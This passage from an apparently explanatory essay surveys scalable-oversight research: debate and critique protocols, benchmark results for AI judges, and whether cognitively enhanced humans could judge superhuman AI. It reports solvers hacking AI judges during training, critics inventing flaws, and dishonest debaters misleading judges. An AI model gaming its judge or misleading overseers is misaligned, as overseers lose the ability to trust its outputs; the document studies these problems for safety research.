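Protocols that should make the judge's job easier can fail in training too. The Google DeepMind researchers found that asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking than asking it about one. When they had the solver write its answer as short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format left the solver less effort for the maths.

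Prover-estimator debate, which was designed to handle obfuscated arguments, has also had a first test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long texts with verifiable answers. They set the rewards to match the theory's assumptions and still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. A protocol with better theoretical guarantees may need as much trial and error as a simpler one before it works better in practice.

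### Helping the judge check

A less ambitious approach gives the judge a written critique instead of a debate. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues showed that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues showed the same for computer code. According to Elasky and colleagues, both lines of work found that critics sometimes invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise.

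Later results suggest that most of the benefit of a debate comes from this one critique. Elasky and colleagues had judges rule on solutions shown alone, with a single critique, or with a full debate. The scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

| Judge and task | Solution alone | With one critique | With a full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
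| Opus 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, maths | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first four rows, one critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points, and the rest of the debate changed it by no more than 2 points. In the other four rows, one critique made almost no difference, and a full debate lowered the weakest judge's score on maths by 5 points.

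The extra computing power doesn't explain the gains, at least on code. Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that also defended its own answer. Compared with using one consultant, this didn't significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's verdicts, and it made the smallest judge's verdicts worse.

The critic has to be good, too. Where critiques helped, the judges' scores ended up within about 3 points of the critic's own score, so the judges were in effect relying on the critic's ability. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic that couldn't think before writing often claimed several flaws and withdrew them one by one before finding the real one, by which time the judge no longer trusted it. People may gain less from written advice than these AI judges did from critiques. When Recchia and colleagues gave people GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answers, accuracy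 did not improve.

Another way to help the judge is to make the answer easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that such training aims at legible reasoning and not directly at true conclusions. A solution can be easy to follow and still be wrong, as with the three people's pictures, but a judge who checked the sum in a legible solution would have found that mistake easily.

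In 2025, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues published a benchmark for comparing oversight protocols. Carro and colleagues cite it as an example of creating the capability gap by withholding tools from the judge, whereas most earlier experiments withheld a text. Either judge could do better with the missing resource, so such a benchmark is useful for ranking protocols under one set of conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how a judge with poorer reasoning would do.

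### When the protocol needs a better judge

Improving the protocol and improving the judge are not always alternatives, because in several experiments the protocol did not help until the judge was good enough. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once a weak judge passes a capability threshold that depends on the task. Judges below the threshold mostly summarised the critic instead of checking it, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Gemma 7B may have been below the threshold too.

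The Google DeepMind researchers found a more direct sign of the judge's limits when they kept the solver fixed and trained the critic using the correct answers. When they rewarded the critic for deciding whether a solution was right, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to change, and a better critic would not fix either problem.

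In the earlier formula, *j* + *r*(*c* − *j*), a better protocol can raise *c*, the accuracy a perfect listener would reach, but this doesn't help a judge whose *r* is zero. A stronger judge therefore makes a better protocol more valuable, as long as the debaters still know things the judge doesn't.

The word limits are another case where the judge restricts the protocol. The Google DeepMind researchers needed them because their judge favoured long critiques, and they acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. They suggest that a strong enough judge might allow longer critiques without the critic dominating. If so, part of the gain from a better judge would come from the longer critiques it allowed, and an experiment that kept the old word limit would miss that part.

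Debate in training may also change which people need to be good judges. In their post, the Google DeepMind researchers expect existing AI models to do most of the judging for the next generation, partly because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. People would instead design the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. The researchers arrived at the word limit through this kind of auditing, after noticing that the critic's output was growing and the solver's accuracy was falling. They could see accuracy fall because they had the answers to the maths problems. Without an answer key, the protocol's designer would have to recognise that the verdicts had gone wrong, which takes many of the same abilities as judging.

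## Would cognitively enhanced humans be able to oversee more capable AI?

Enhanced humans could probably oversee somewhat more capable AI than people can today, but nobody can say how much more, because no such people exist. The writers who argue hardest for enhancement want enhanced people to work out how to build safe superhuman AI, and say little or nothing about having them judge debates or run an amplification tree. The case for enhanced overseers therefore rests mostly on what is known about ordinary overseers.

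### What the advocates of enhancement propose

The best-known case for enhancing human intelligence is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and suggest using the time to make people more intelligent. They think a failed first attempt at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt. They also think today's researchers are nowhere near able to get it right the first time.

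Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from AI alignment to work on enhancement, gives a target. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, argues that humanity will probably have to solve philosophical problems to get safely through the creation of AGI (AI with general abilities like a person's). He thinks these problems are beyond everyone now alive, given the few decades available. He therefore wants many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so there is roughly a 1% chance that even one such person is alive today. ("Intelligence amplification" here means changing the person, unlike Christiano's amplification, which gives the person assistants.)

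Benson-Tilsen wants to improve judging and interrogating, among other abilities, but he doesn't propose that enhanced people oversee AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he says he will probably keep working on enhancement because he expects it to lower the risk that AGI destroys humanity, and he asks readers for counterarguments.

Benson-Tilsen believes that genetic change before birth is the method that will work. Researchers can already use DNA to predict more than 12% of the variation in IQ. He estimates that a child whose genome was ten standard deviations above average on that prediction would gain about 50 IQ points. To gain seven standard deviations of IQ from the same amount of selection, researchers would need to predict about half of the variation. The effects would also have to keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. Nobody yet knows how to give an engineered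 cell the chemical markings on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs. Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but he estimates that it would, optimistically, add at most two to three standard deviations.

The smaller of these gains would add much less to oversight than the larger ones, because many people already have the abilities that the smaller gains would produce. The table starts from a person of average intelligence.

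| Source of the gain | Resulting IQ | How common that level is today |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in adults, optimistic ceiling | 130 to 145 | 1 in 44 to 1 in 740 |
| Genetic change before birth, with today's predictions | 150 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| Benson-Tilsen's goal | 205 | about 1 in a trillion |

About 3.5 million people already have an IQ of 150 or more, so a developer who wanted judges at that level could hire some now. To produce judges of a kind that doesn't yet exist, the first two methods would have to start from people, or parents, who were already exceptional.

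### Choosing and training judges from people alive today

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow arguments and gives up a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than they could alone. A judge who welcomes arguments that flatter a bias would end up more biased, because the debaters would learn to supply those arguments. Debate might therefore work only above some level of judging ability. Irving and Askell called this model an intuition, and they didn't know which side of that level people are on. The level could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them.

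Irving and Askell proposed finding, training or assembling "superjudges", modeled on the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified in his Good Judgment Project. These amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed accurate for years. Their skill came partly from particular methods, and it improved with practice and teamwork. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still improved accuracy one to two years later.

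To estimate roughly what selection could achieve, suppose a developer tests 100,000 people and keeps the best 100, who score on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at judging real debates, they would be about 1.7 standard deviations better than average at judging. If IQ had the same correlation with judging skill, the 50-point gain from enhancement would also add about 1.7 standard deviations, but a generation later. Nobody has measured either correlation.

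A developer could select judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or recognised experts, but Irving and Askell were not certain that good filters exist. Skill at judging might not carry over from one subject to another, and expert knowledge does not replace it, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

They also argued that judges can meet a lower standard, because when people disagree or don't know, an AI can usually do nothing while people think for longer. Waiting is easier to accept for a single risky decision than when a developer is racing others.

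Their programme has made less progress than the protocols. In forum comments, Irving says he still hopes for more experiments with human participants. The assumption that some people are reliably better judges, even on new subjects, is not much better tested than the assumption that enhanced people would be.

### Where Yudkowsky and Irving disagree

Yudkowsky and Irving debated for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference, in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised his hand higher the more he disagreed. According to the forum user gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent AI, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

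A company that chose its judges by careful testing would still be one of the "close neighbors" of today's companies, so on Yudkowsky's view that reform would probably fall short. But his claim is about institutions, and someone could accept it and still doubt that enhancement is the remedy, because a careless organisation can overrule or ignore very able people.

Irving, who co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, doesn't expect today's methods to carry over smoothly. In an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026, he predicted a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. He and Yudkowsky both expect serious trouble above the human level, but they disagree about whether unenhanced humans can deal with it.

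How much an enhanced judge would add depends on which of the judge's abilities limits a protocol. Neither Irving's optimism about protocols nor Yudkowsky's pessimism about institutions settles how much that would be.

### Would they know enough?

People who learned faster and remembered more could master several fields that now take a career each. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, an example from Irving and Askell, takes knowledge of both medicine and law, which one enhanced judge might have.

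A panel of a doctor and a lawyer could also provide knowledge that a single judge lacks, and the debaters can supply many of the missing facts. The rules of the debate matter too, as Irving and Askell saw in an informal trial. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. An expert judge would have avoided the misunderstanding, but so would a layperson who could check their understanding with the debaters.

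The best argument for a judge who learns faster is that a superhuman AI may use many concepts that no member of a human panel has learned. But the judge would have to learn these concepts from the AIs, and a dishonest debater could teach a version that suits its case. The judge would still need the opposing debater to know the concept well enough to object. For questions that existing specialists can understand between them, enhancement adds little that a developer couldn't get by hiring more people.

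### Would they reason better?

The strongest reason to expect enhanced people to be better overseers is that they would reason better. They could hold more steps in mind and settle larger questions without splitting them up. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, a judge who could reliably decide questions two levels higher in the argument needed only a sixteenth as many judgements. Enhanced people might also cope with problems that can't be split up. The twenty physicists who divided up the open problems of 1905 needed one person who could see that all the problems rested on the same wrong assumption.

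One difficulty is that there would be few cognitively enhanced judges. If 100 of them each made 40 careful judgements a day for 250 days a year, they would make a million a year. The published version of doubly-efficient debate needs about 20 million human judgements to settle a single dispute when human answers vary, which would take all 100 judges 20 years. A tighter protocol would need fewer, but a large training run would still need far more judgements than they could make.

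Developers would therefore train a model to predict the enhanced judges' verdicts, as they already do with ordinary raters. As with amplification, the model's own ability would limit the result, so part of the gain would be lost. The shortage of enhanced judges matters less if they only audit a sample of verdicts.

Enhanced people could be more useful as graders of sandwiching experiments, which stop working at the top of the human range because nobody can score the answers. If enhanced people could reliably answer questions that the best present experts can't, they could score protocols in which those experts were the judges. This would give researchers direct evidence about oversight slightly above today's human level, which no present experiment can provide. Researchers would first need to confirm that the enhanced people's answers were right, perhaps by using math problems whose solutions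 anyone competent can check.

A judge with better reasoning ability would still need a good opponent in the debate. In his comments, Irving says that prover-estimator debate needs two debaters who know roughly the same things, for example because they are copies of one model. If the first debater is a much stronger model, it can build arguments that the second can't answer. An enhanced judge would then have to find flaws that the second debater couldn't. Enhancement helps most when an opponent can point to the flaw but an ordinary person can't follow the explanation.

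### Would they be harder to mislead?

Someone who notices more gaps in an argument should be harder to fool, and Yudkowsky's worry about people with an IQ of 90 suggests that he thinks ability matters for this. But the psychological studies found that people's tendency to favour their own side had little or no relation to intelligence. This is a serious problem for enhancement by genetic prediction, because the predictions are for IQ. Benson-Tilsen wants wisdom and judgement as well, and calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient proxy for problem-solving ability. Even if IQ is good enough for predicting who can find solutions, it may be a poor predictor of who will resist a persuasive wrong one.

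Enhancement could in principle aim at other traits. Benson-Tilsen suggests a child could also be "genomically disposed to be exceptionally healthy and sane". Sanity in his sense might help, but he doesn't offer a way to predict whether an adult will resist manipulation. Nobody has built a test of how well someone resists manipulation by an AI that adapts to them.

Irving points to a systematic error that enhanced researchers could easily share: "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". This matters because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on AI that does safety research. If an AI proposed a way to align its successor, enhanced people who had trained since childhood to solve that problem would have strong reasons to want the proposal to succeed. They would be better at checking it, but also better at finding reasons to dismiss objections.

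Irving thinks that some protocols may be robust to certain kinds of systematic error, which would demand less of the judge. Ordinary debate may also help if the judge is willing to listen. Irving and Askell suggest testing this with an experiment in which employers received about 5,000 CVs and responded differently to otherwise identical ones depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. If a debater argued against a candidate because of the name, an opponent could point this out, and at least some judges would probably change their minds. Researchers can measure people's willingness to accept correction today by giving them debates that go against their views and counting how often they switch to the right answer and how often to the wrong one.

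Enhancement could also change what a judge values. Benson-Tilsen considers this risk much higher for brain emulation, a computer simulation of a scanned human brain, than for the other methods. In amplification, any such change would affect the whole tree.

### Would AI overtake them?

An enhanced person's ability would stay fixed while AI kept improving. In most of the games that researchers used to model oversight, a single gain in the human's ability maintained the same odds of success for only a limited time. Enhancement before birth would also be slow to help, because nobody yet has a technique for it, and once one exists, the first judges would need about 20 years to grow up.

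One commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, who had researched enhancement for a few years before leaving to work on AI alignment, thought genetic methods could achieve a lot over several generations but that there wasn't nearly enough time for even one. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nothing slows AI development. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time for a child to grow up. If Christiano's estimate is even roughly right, Benson-Tilsen is probably wrong, unless governments or companies intervene.

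Some defenders of stronger judges reply that people never have to oversee the final system, only the next one, which can then help with the one after it. The interview with Christiano partly supports this. He thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. As Patel summarises it, the hope is that the AIs themselves will find the solution along the way.

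This reply supports improving judges now more than enhancing future ones. A person at the bottom of a chain of overseers directly helps only with the first step, which is overseeing the next system. By the time today's newborns are adults, that system may already be far above human level, which would make the first step the hardest.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more complete answer because their proposal includes a halt to building more capable AI, during which AI can't overtake enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen remarks that a delay is useful only if someone has a way out of the problem at the end of it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down, though he considered it hard to achieve.

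But a halt long enough for enhanced children to grow up would also give ordinary researchers those 20 or more years to improve protocols, train judges and run the experiments that Irving and Askell asked for. The case for enhancement then depends on whether present humans would still fail with that extra time. Benson-Tilsen is convinced they would, and writes that enhancement is the only way forward for humanity. He argues that the philosophical problems are too hard for anyone alive. This is difficult to test, because nobody can tell in advance how able a person must be to solve an unsolved problem. If a halt lasted only ten years, the first enhanced children would still be at school when development resumed, and developers would have to choose judges from people alive today.
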